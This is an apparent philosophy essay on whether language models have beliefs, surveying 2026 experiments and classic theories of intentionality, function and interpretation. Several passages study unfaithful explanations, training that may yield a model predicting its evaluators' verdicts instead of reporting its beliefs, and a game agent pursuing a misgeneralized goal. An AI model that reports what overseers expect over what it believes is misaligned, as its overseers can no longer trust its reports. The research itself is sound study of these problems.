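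The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is one level better on safety, efficacy contributes 2 points in favour of A and safety contributes 1.5 in favour of B, so we predict that the model will choose A because of its efficacy.

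Such formulas correctly predicted 80 per cent of choices in new problems, but the attribute that the model named matched the formula's main reason only 61 per cent of the time. Chance accounts for a good part of this agreement. At most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, so whenever the formula predicted the choice correctly, naming one of these at random would produce a match at least a third of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes were nearly tied. When one attribute clearly dominated, the model named a different one in only 11 per cent of cases.

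The formula could have been wrong about the reason, so the researchers also removed attributes from the problems. In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the formula's, removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The models' choices were therefore better evidence of their reasons than their explanations were. With extra reasoning, the explanations matched the choices more closely for three of the four models.

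Freedman and Toni call these priorities "superficial beliefs", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism. They could be beliefs about which attribute helps patients most, since the prompt supplied the goal, or preferences for some attributes over others. We can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Information that a network doesn't use

A network can also contain information that it fails to act on. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. An ideal assistant would use Bayes' rule to update its credences about the user's tastes and recommend the flight with the highest expected value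 for that user.

The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. One had learned to imitate the ideal assistant, including its wrong guesses when it had little evidence, and the other had learned from the flights users chose. On new problems, the imitator agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other version. When the imitator disagreed, it usually picked the ideal assistant's second choice rather than its third.

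Probes could read credences about the user's tastes from both networks, though more accurately from the imitator. To test whether the networks used these credences, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the activations with the average pattern for a user with a particular taste, such as a strong preference for cheap flights. The imitator's recommendation mostly changed when the ideal assistant's would have changed and otherwise stayed the same. It scored 77 per cent on this measure and the other network scored 52 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. Probes could still read the imitator's credences in the upper layers, but changing them there did not have this effect.

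Finally, the researchers used a formula to calculate the best recommendation from the credences that the probes had read. For the imitator, these recommendations matched the ideal assistant's 86 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the network's own recommendations did (84 per cent). For the other version, they matched 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the network's own. So the second network apparently had information about users that it didn't use in its recommendations. Here the activations revealed more than the decisions, much as decisions had revealed more than reports in the medical tasks. But the probes were trained on the ideal assistant's correct credences, so they may extract more from the activations than the network could.

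### Can we train a model to report what it believes?

We could try to make models' reports match their beliefs by rewarding honest answers. Friedl and colleagues ask whether this would work for questions whose answers developers can't check. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. By this definition, a football referee who calls a player offside because he relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but wrong.

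Their assumptions make the task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Training also produces an agent that performs as well as possible in every training situation. The developers can reward answers based only on what they can observe.

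Suppose engineers train a model to say whether computer programs are correct, using only programs so simple that the engineers never misjudge them. The model can earn every reward either by saying whether each program is correct or by saying what the engineers would conclude. These two policies give different answers only when a program has a bug that the engineers would miss, and the training contains no such program.

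Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not distinguish between agents that do equally well, it may produce one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts instead of reporting its beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make one in some other situation. If they do make mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every agent that earns the most reward predicts the verdicts.

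Economists have payment rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting her actual degrees of belief. These rules depend on her wanting the money each time, whereas developers want a model to stay honest even when nobody is rewarding it.

The theorem shows only that training can't guarantee honesty if it rewards behaviour and doesn't favour any of the equally successful agents over the others. A training process might still favour honest answers, perhaps because they take less computation than predicting what engineers would say. Developers could also use the model's activations in addition to its behaviour.

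Researchers can use the test of conditional independence only on cases where they know the true state. For a medical diagnosis, they can wait to see whether the patient becomes ill. But if nobody can find the bug in a program, they can't tell whether the model's actions contain information about the bug that its reports leave out, at least until the program crashes.

### Whose beliefs are these?

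The report and the decision we attribute to one model may come from different conversations with the same network. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the network write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, a network whose reasoning led it to suspect a player in the game Werewolf would keep giving that suspicion a high probability, while the same network in another conversation might not.

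A model's answers in one conversation helped to predict its decisions about the same case in another, though answers from the same conversation as the decision generally helped more. So we can attribute some beliefs to the network as a whole, while others exist only in one conversation. A person who thinks through a hard question on two different days may also reach different conclusions, but she usually remembers the earlier one, whereas a model normally starts a new conversation without any record of the previous one.

 

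The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. The information stored in a network's fixed weights seems to fail this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network's activations do change when a user supplies examples or corrections. If Helton is right, a network could have active beliefs during a conversation even though the information in its weights never counts as a standing belief.

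A reported belief might also belong to a persona. Smolin and Wilder cite Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) among those who have distinguished the persona from the network and the single conversation. If we treat a conversation as role play, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest, a reported credence belongs primarily to the character. None of the experiments above compared personas, but the same tests would apply. Suppose we ask a model to play a doctor who understates every risk. If the character reports a credence of 0.1 for every patient and treats hardly anyone, ill or healthy, its reports explain its decisions, and we can attribute the low credence to the character. If it gives the same reports but mostly treats the patients who are ill, its decisions depend on information that its reports leave out.

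### Belief, acceptance and fragments

Friedman and Duede use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. On their account, a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across practical contexts, while an acceptance can change with what is at stake. They argue that truth probes can't distinguish the two. An acceptance would also affect a model's outputs, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief.

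A person's beliefs can be fragmented, meaning that they guide the person in some contexts but not in others. For example, someone may be able to dial a phone number but unable to say it. If a model's beliefs are fragmented in this way, a probe trained on one kind of prompt might find a belief that has no effect when the model does a different task.

Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying models' behaviour in many contexts. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produces much more local signals only after watching the fish hunt.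 When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Smolin and Wilder varied the penalty for a mistake so that the threshold for acting was 33, 20, 10 or 5 per cent. For capable models, a single number per case predicted the decisions well even as the stakes changed, as we would expect of a credence. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a fuller test would also change the evidence. Behaviour alone isn't enough. The flight experiments needed probes and changes to the activations to show that one network had information it wasn't using. Friedman and Duede leave room for such methods, provided that observations of behaviour guide them.

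### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, drawn from different philosophical theories. These conditions require internal states to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as evolution or training.

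One of the main examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Othello has four possible opening moves. A network trained without any of the games that start with one particular opening move played those games just as well, so it couldn't have been relying on memorised games.

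The evidence about action is weaker. A language model on its own only produces text, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether that text is stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find that the behaviour of language models in games is suggestive but not decisive evidence that the models have goals.

The 2026 experiments strengthen the case that language models have beliefs. In the most capable models, a single inferred credence predicts many decisions, including those with new wording or subjects, and the model's own report predicts that credence well. This provides the stability that was missing, at least for yes-or-no questions.

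These studies provide much less evidence about desires than about beliefs. In nearly every case, the researchers supplied the goal, such as diagnosing a patient, finding the werewolf or choosing the better drug. Most of the decisions were also isolated, and Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to go beyond isolated decisions. To show that a model has a desire of its own, researchers would have to find a goal that it keeps pursuing across tasks without being told to.

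## How do designed systems differ from organisms?

Suppose researchers found that a language model pursued the same goal in every task without being told to. Some philosophers would still deny that the goal was the model's own, because people made the model and use it for their own purposes. They would say the same about its beliefs. Organisms, by contrast, had no designer and have to keep themselves alive. To find out whether this matters for belief, we have to examine the proposed differences separately.

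### Does a machine's meaning come from its users?

A red traffic light means "stop" because people treat it that way. Philosophers say such a sign has derived intentionality, because it is about something only as a result of people's thoughts and habits. A driver's thought that she must stop doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without getting its meaning from anyone else's thoughts.

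Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that computers have only the derived sort. His target was a program that answered questions about short stories. For example, if a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could work out that he hadn't eaten it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies them all only by shape. With good enough rules, he answers as well as a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

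Searle concludes that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. In his view, we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He also rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He argues that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

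Defenders of AI reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can still say that he would then contain a second system whose beliefs he doesn't share. Searle objects that they have no argument for this except that the system gives good answers in Chinese. But he has little argument that the second system knows only about the shapes of the symbols, beyond the fact that this is all he knows about them himself.

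Searle accepts that an artefact could think. He thinks a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours obviously could, and that one with a different chemistry perhaps could too, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. His argument therefore concerns the difference between programs and brains, not whether a system was designed.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) attacks the idea of original intentionality. His example is the device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a state that means "this is a quarter", and if a worthless metal disc puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses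 the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa" and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

Searle could accept all this, since a coin detector is an artefact. Dennett next argues that we are in the same position. In his thought experiment, you want to sleep until the year 2401, so you build a robot to protect your capsule. You can't steer the robot while you sleep, so it has to find its own energy, foresee dangers, make alliances with other robots and set itself new goals. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however clever it is. But according to Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived from evolution in the same way as the robot's is derived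 from you.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to a later essay by Dennett, argues that he fails to show either that human thoughts have only derived content or that the distinction between derived and non-derived content is empty. One weakness in comparing natural selection to the Pepsi franchise is that the franchise includes people who can think about quarter-balboas, whereas natural selection doesn't think about anything. Dennett himself says that the process contains no representation at all, so evolution had no meanings to pass on to us. His story about genes is then better understood as an explanation of how original intentionality could arise.

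On this view, we have original intentionality, but it is harder to deny that machines could have it too. If a process without thoughts can produce states that are about something, it seems it could still do so if people set it going. A child whose parents chose some of her genes would still have beliefs of her own. Original intentionality depends on whether the process gives a system's states the right sort of function.

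### Can training give a state a function?

A heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic sound, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, while the sound didn't. Ruth Millikan uses this kind of history to explain content. Frogs have a brain state that makes them snap at whatever is in front of them. This state persisted because it often led frogs to food, so on her account it represents food. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its brain state misrepresents the pellet.

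Fred Dretske came to a similar view from the study of information. A doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate that someone is at the door, but it doesn't carry that information if a short circuit can also cause it. People gave the bell its function, so its meaning is derived. Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and he found them in learning. If an animal learns to use an internal state to guide its behaviour because the state indicates food, the state acquires the function of indicating food.

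The two accounts differ over what is innate. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Millikan can say that its states already have content, while Dretske denied that any beliefs are innate. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its function and when it can be mistaken, and questioned whether anything marks that line. Language models have something like it, because their developers stop changing the weights on a particular day.

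Dennett reports that Dretske thought the robot with the capsule would have only assigned functions when it left the workshop, but could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings. On Dretske's account, a trained system is therefore a better candidate for belief than a programmed one.

In a 1987 thought experiment that tests such theories, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write articles on philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts at all. Millikan and Dretske must agree that it has no thoughts, because nothing in its head has a history of selection or learning.

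Many people find it absurd to deny that Swampman has beliefs. We could predict its behaviour by attributing Davidson's beliefs to it, so an interpretationist would say it has them from the moment it appears. Millikan replies that she is describing what beliefs are in the actual world, not analysing the everyday word "belief". She compares this to chemists saying that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. An imaginary liquid that only looks like water isn't a counterexample to their claim, and in her view an accident that will never happen isn't a counterexample to hers.

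The same puzzle arises for software. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. The resulting model would answer every question as the trained model does and give the same results with every probe, but on Millikan's account its states would be about nothing. An ordinary copy, by contrast, inherits the trained model's history, since someone made it because the original worked. On a theory of this kind, we therefore can't determine content from the weights alone. This is less of a problem in practice, because developers can usually say where a set of weights came from.

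It is not yet clear whether training is the kind of selection that confers functions. Each step of training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this does confer functions, since a pattern of weights persists because of what it does. They acknowledge that changes in weights, unlike mutations, aren't random, but they see no reason why this should matter for content.

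Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that training may give a language model's states functions but doubts that those functions concern the world. The model learns to predict words from other words. A model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything would presumably learn to continue the text just as well, even though its states would have nothing to be about.

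This worry is a modern form of the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad illustrated in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a network's activations could refer to things in the world, which they call referential grounding. They think this requires at least a causal connection through which the activations carry information about what they represent, and a history of selection or learning that makes it possible for the activations to be wrong.

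The causal connection is the easier part. A model that writes about Birmingham has never been there, but people who have been there wrote some of its training text. We are also connected to Aristotle only through texts and what other people tell us, and we can still think about him.

Searle and his opponents largely agree that the model needs more than a camera. Searle imagines that some of the symbols entering his room come from a robot's television camera and that some of those he hands out move its arms. He would understand no more than before. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. The network would be as closely tied to the senses as any system could be, but like a language model, it would only be predicting the next item in a stream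 of data that others had produced.

Structure alone can't make a state about red either. Researchers gave GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and it could then work out the numbers for other colours. Its representations of colours evidently stand in something like the right relations to one another. But it is easy to find two sets of things with the same structure. A list of musical notes, for example, might match a list of colours.

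Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a history that ties a model's outputs to the facts. Their clearest case is the later stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. If the raters reward true answers, the model learns to match both the text and the world. They also suggest that a prompt with examples can set a standard of correctness for a task, and that a model can infer such standards from text about a narrow subject, as when it learns the rules of noughts and crosses.

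Grindrod thinks that training on ratings is too minor a step to make the difference between meaning and no meaning. GPT-3 did impressive things before anyone had trained it on ratings, and these abilities made people ask about meaning in the first place. The objection shows that such training doesn't explain why models are so capable, but the training might still give their states content, since a small change in history may matter a great deal, as the journey to Panama did for the coin detector.

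A better answer is that the original training may already be enough to give a network's states functions. Natural selection favours only what leads to more descendants, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts contribute. Similarly, if a network develops a state that tracks where cities are because this helps it predict text, then tracking where cities are is the state's function. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if being trained only to predict words ruled out representing the world, then evolving only to reproduce would rule it out for us. On this account, a model trained on the artificial language would have no world-directed functions, because no facts about the world would explain why its states improved its predictions.

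But it isn't clear exactly what a state with such a function is supposed to track. Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because those are what the states reliably respond to. Millikan would say that they represent food. A state of a language model might likewise have the function of tracking cities, what people write about cities, or only certain patterns of words. Tracking each of these helped to reduce the prediction error, and Millikan's and Neander's accounts would imply different answers about which one the state represents.

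Grindrod thinks that a model's *text* can be meaningful even if its internal states are not. Someone who has only overheard the name "Birmingham" can use it to refer to the city by relying on others who know the place, and he argues that a model can do the same. If so, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" may have produced a true sentence without believing it. Grounded internal states wouldn't guarantee beliefs either, because to be a belief, a state must also play a belief's role in what the system does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding still matters for belief, because a state with no content can't be a belief.

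### Do only organisms have goals of their own?

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) contrasts a watch with a tree. A watchmaker makes the wheels of a watch and assembles them for a purpose that isn't the watch's, and the watch can't replace a missing wheel, repair itself or produce other watches. A tree makes its own leaves from outside materials, and the leaves in turn keep the tree alive. Kant called things like trees natural purposes, because each is in a sense both cause and effect of itself. He added that we can't help judging organisms this way, but that this doesn't prove that nature has purposes.

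In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a more exact form, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars rather than its own parts. Maturana and Varela called cells machines, and at first they held that observers attribute purposes to cells, which have none of their own. Varela later changed his mind and came closer to Kant's view.

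Daniel Nicholson argues in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) that an organism's purposes are intrinsic, because its activities serve to maintain the organism itself, whereas a machine's purposes are extrinsic, because it serves the people who make or use it. The parts of an organism also depend on the whole, since they develop within it and soon decay outside it, while a machine's parts exist before it is assembled and can be stored for years.

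Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined agency in terms of self-maintenance in 2009. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, regulate its interaction with those surroundings, and do so according to norms that come from its own need to continue existing. A bacterium in sugary water satisfies all three conditions. It produces its own membrane. It swims in straight lines and changes direction less often when the sugar is getting more concentrated, so it doesn't merely drift towards food. Reaching the sugar is a success for the bacterium because it would fall apart without energy, so no observer has to supply that standard.

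A language model doesn't produce its own weights or hardware, and it continues to exist whether its answers are right or wrong. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros concluded in 2024 that language models therefore aren't autonomous agents. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for an AI system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, although its objectives still depend on human design and use.

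Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin reply in a 2021 article that this contrast relies on the machines of the last century. Bongard had helped build a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body by moving, and found a new way to walk after losing part of a leg. He and Levin also helped make "xenobots", small clusters of frog cells whose shapes came from a computer program that imitated evolution. A xenobot is both designed and alive, and it closes its wounds when cut. Bongard and Levin conclude that a system can be both a machine and an organism, and that we should ask what each system can do.

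They are right that nothing about design excludes self-maintenance. But a supporter of Nicholson can point out that a xenobot repairs itself using mechanisms that evolved in frogs rather than being designed. A defender of Barandiaran's definition can accept the conclusion, because the definition concerns how a system works, not who made it. If an AI system earned money, paid for its own computers and replaced them when they broke, it would partly meet the conditions. Today's language models do none of this without people, so the reply shows at most that future machines could have goals of their own in this sense.

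The definition is harder to apply to the goals of organisms, some of which don't serve survival. A salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. People go on hunger strikes, take up smoking and spend their evenings on chess problems. Barandiaran has suggested in later work that habits can also sustain themselves, since each repetition makes the next more likely, and that they can give rise to norms beyond survival. That would account for smoking. But such habits needn't depend on metabolism, which makes it less obvious why a machine couldn't have them.

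### One theory for both?

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from about 2005 onwards, aims to describe organisms and machines with the same mathematics. Free energy here is a number that measures how badly a system's credences fit its sensor readings. If *q*(*h*) is the system's credence in a hidden state *h*, and *s* is the reading it receives, then

*F* = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *q*(*h*) · ln( *q*(*h*) / Pr(*h* and *s*) )

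In the earlier example, the robot's sensor reads "open" in front of a door. The probability of this reading together with an open door was 0.4, and together with a closed door it was 0.1. If the robot keeps its credence that the door is open at 0.5, *F* is 0.92. At 0.8, *F* falls to 0.69, and at 0.9 it rises to 0.73. The credence that minimises free energy is therefore 0.8, the same value that Bayes' rule gives.

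The robot can't reduce its free energy below 0.69 by revising its beliefs, because 0.69 is how surprising the reading was. To go lower, it has to act so that it receives less surprising readings. Suppose an animal's model of the world predicts that its body is at 37 degrees. A reading of 35 is then surprising, and the animal can reduce free energy by moving into the sun. Friston proposes that anything that keeps itself in existence must, on average, behave as if it were minimising free energy, and that we can therefore treat its internal states as beliefs about what lies outside it.

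This requires us to know where the system ends. Friston uses the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. Suppose rain in the hills raises a river, and the river floods a cellar. The river's level is a Markov blanket between the rain and the flood, because once we know the level, knowing how much it rained doesn't help us predict the flood.

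McGregor and colleagues note that work on the free energy principle tends to look for a single correct belief state for each system. That would be very useful, since their own framework allows so many attributions, but it works only if the system has one correct boundary. Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that the theory doesn't supply one. They say that a Markov blanket is originally a property of a statistical model, and that supporters of the principle treat it as a physical boundary such as a cell membrane. In a model where rain in the hills raises a river that floods a cellar, the river level is a Markov blanket between the rain and the cellar, but it isn't the cellar's physical boundary. If we add local rain, which tends to come with rain in the hills and runs straight into the cellar, the river level alone is no longer a blanket,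 even though we have changed only our list of variables.

Friston and his colleagues have since tried to derive the boundary from how a physical system changes over time, rather than from a modeller's choice. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that we still have to decide which physical variables to include. Treating the principle only as a way of building models avoids this objection, but then we can't use it to identify which systems have goals of their own. Manuel Baltieri and two colleagues showed in 2020 that the principle even fits the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that close a steam engine's valve when the engine runs too fast.

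### What can we do to a model that we can't do to a person?

If a psychologist asks someone for their credence in a claim, gives them some evidence and asks again, the psychologist can't then find out how they would have responded to different evidence, because they remember the first experiment. A researcher can save the state of a language model, continue from it in a hundred different ways, and know that every difference between the answers comes from the prompts or from the random choice of tokens. She can also record and change any activation, and make as many copies of the model as she can afford to run.

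Such editing settled whether the network trained on Othello moves represented the position of the pieces or only recorded the moves, leaving the probe to work out the position. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when researchers edited the activations for a single square, the network's predictions changed to suit the edited board, even when the resulting position could never occur in a real game. They also describe a method that traces the steps by which a model gets from input to output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku composed a rhyming poem, features for possible rhymes became active before it started the line that would end with one of them, which would be very hard to show in a human poet.

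Researchers can experiment on a model's training history. To find out whether an internal state developed because it helped the model predict text about cities, they could train a second network without any such text and see whether the state appears. Biologists can't rerun a frog's evolution without flies to find out what one of its brain states evolved to do.

The difference is one of degree, however. Neuroscientists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and can switch individual neurons in living animals on and off with light, whereas outside researchers usually can't inspect the weights of the leading commercial models. A system that has sent emails or changed files can't be completely reset either, because resetting it doesn't recall the emails. Even a complete record of a system doesn't by itself explain it. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves by thousands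 of separate rules of thumb. If so, researchers could know every number in the network and still find no short description of what it believes.

We also know exactly what developers train a system to do, which we never know about a person, but the system may learn to pursue something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a program they trained to play a video game. The program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't determine which of them the program would learn to pursue.

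The same problem arose with the toad. A follower of Millikan might say that the program's behaviour has the function of reaching the coin, since that is what earned the reward, and that the program is making a mistake when it runs past. But to predict what the program will do next, we need to know that it heads for the right-hand end. The function that training confers can therefore differ from the goal that organises the system's behaviour. The same is true of people, who use contraception although natural selection favoured their desires because those desires led to children. Dennett made the same point about the robot with the capsule, since another robot might persuade it to join a project that had nothing to do with protecting its owner.

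A language model's aims are harder to assess than those of the program in the game, because almost any aim is compatible with predicting the next token well, as long as it doesn't interfere with prediction. Developers who know the training objective know what the system was rewarded for. To learn what it aims at, they still have to test it in situations where different aims would lead to different behaviour, as moving the coin did in the game.

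### Belief, consciousness and interests

Self-maintenance seems neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed may depend on machines and nurses to stay alive and still believe that it is Tuesday. Her cells continue to maintain themselves, but that isn't why we attribute the belief to her. A bacterium maintains itself very well, but hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs.

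Self-maintenance does seem to explain how things can go well or badly *for* a system. A drought is bad for an oak even though the oak has no beliefs about it. If a language model has a false belief about the weather, this may be bad for the people who rely on the model, but it is harder to say why it would be bad for the model. Philosophers who think interests depend on desires or feelings would explain this differently, but they too need to appeal to more than the ability to represent the world.

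For those who follow Millikan or Dretske, the history of a system's states bears directly on whether it has beliefs, because that history determines what the states are about and when they are wrong. History matters much less to interpretationists and dispositionalists, since Swampman, an imagined duplicate of Davidson created by chance, behaves the same way Davidson does. Design by itself does not count against belief on any of these views, and even Searle allows that people could build a thinking machine.

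Consciousness is a separate matter unless belief depends on it. Freire and colleagues point out that people can attribute planning or self-control to a system without attributing feelings or welfare to it. But Searle argued in the 1990s that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. If he is right, we can't establish that a language model has beliefs without first finding out whether it could be conscious, which none of the experiments described so far would show.

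## Are there exact facts and laws about what a system believes?

Searle doubted that an unconscious machine could have beliefs. Other philosophers have argued that even in conscious humans there are no exact facts about belief, or no exact laws, for a science to discover. Most of them wrote before anyone could read and change every internal state of a system that holds conversations, so we have to ask whether such access weakens their arguments.

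### Quine's translator

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at the rabbit also points at them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the local words for "is the same as". If he takes them to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "gavagai" can still mean "attached rabbit part", and the speaker's answers fit either translation.

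We can set out Quine's argument in five steps:

1. People learn a language only from what they can observe others say and do.
2. So nothing determines what a speaker means except her dispositions to respond to things that others can observe.
3. Two translation manuals can fit all these dispositions and still give incompatible translations of the same sentences.
4. So there is no fact about which manual is correct.
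5. We describe a belief with a sentence that gives its content, so there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes.

Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation. Dolan (1967) summarised it as the claim that evidence constrains translation manuals but always leaves conflicting ones. Quine held that no fact determines which of these is correct. By contrast, there is a fact about whether a medieval king was left-handed, even if we may never learn it. Quine concluded that science gains little by taking talk of belief at face value, though he accepted it for everyday use.

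He later described a systematic way to produce rival interpretations. Suppose we take "Paris" to refer to Madrid and "Madrid" to refer to Paris. We say that the two cities are each other's partners and that everything else is its own partner. We then take "is in France" to be true of anything whose partner is in France. "Paris is in France" now means that Madrid's partner is in France, which is true because Madrid's partner is Paris. If we reinterpret all other predicates in the same way, every other sentence keeps its truth value too.

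Davidson compared indeterminacy to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison works when a simple rule converts each interpretation into the other, but not when one translation manual translates a sentence as a truth and another translates it as a falsehood. Quine thought such pairs of manuals must exist, but nobody has written out two complete ones for a real language.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a theory in physics either, and physicists don't conclude that there is no fact of the matter. Quine replied that the choice between manuals would remain open even if we knew every truth of physics. This reply is convincing only if meaning depends on nothing but observable responses, as the second step claims. A speaker's brain also contains the states that produce her answers, and studying them might show that she keeps track of whole rabbits.

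### Davidson on why there are no strict laws

In 1973, Davidson asked how we could come to understand such a speaker from scratch, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, in slightly different positions.) Either he has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. What he says depends on both what he believes and what he means, so we can't work out one without assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is largely rational and right about the world, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If our friend knows boats and has a clear view, we conclude that he uses the word differently.

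Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), had already argued that there can be no strict laws connecting the mental with the physical, although mental events are physical events. A strict law has no exceptions. His argument goes as follows:

1. Mental and physical events cause one another. For example, an approaching ship causes someone to believe that a ship is approaching.
2. Where one event causes another, some strict law covers them.
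3. We attribute beliefs by making the believer largely rational, and physics has no such rule, so no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones.
4. So the strict law that covers a mental event and its physical cause or effect must describe both in physical terms.
5. An event that we can describe in physical terms is a physical event, so these mental events are physical.

The fourth step relies on the idea that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. Suppose the event reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper caused the event reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. No law connects the events under those descriptions. But if the first event was a hurricane and the second was the collapse of a bridge, laws about wind and steel may cover both.

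Davidson called his position anomalous monism: "monism" because there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because no strict laws cover mental events described as mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that earlier philosophers thought we could identify thoughts with brain events only after discovering laws that connect them. Davidson's argument requires that there are no such laws. He also held that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically, so the mental depends on the physical even though no formula lets us derive one from the other.

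The controversial step is from rationality to the absence of laws. Like Chisholm, Davidson thought that behaviour reflects a belief only in combination with other attitudes. Answering "Yes" to "Is there life on Mars?" shows that a man believes there is life there only if he also understands English, intends to answer, and so on. Any definition of belief in terms of behaviour therefore needs one more condition about his mind.

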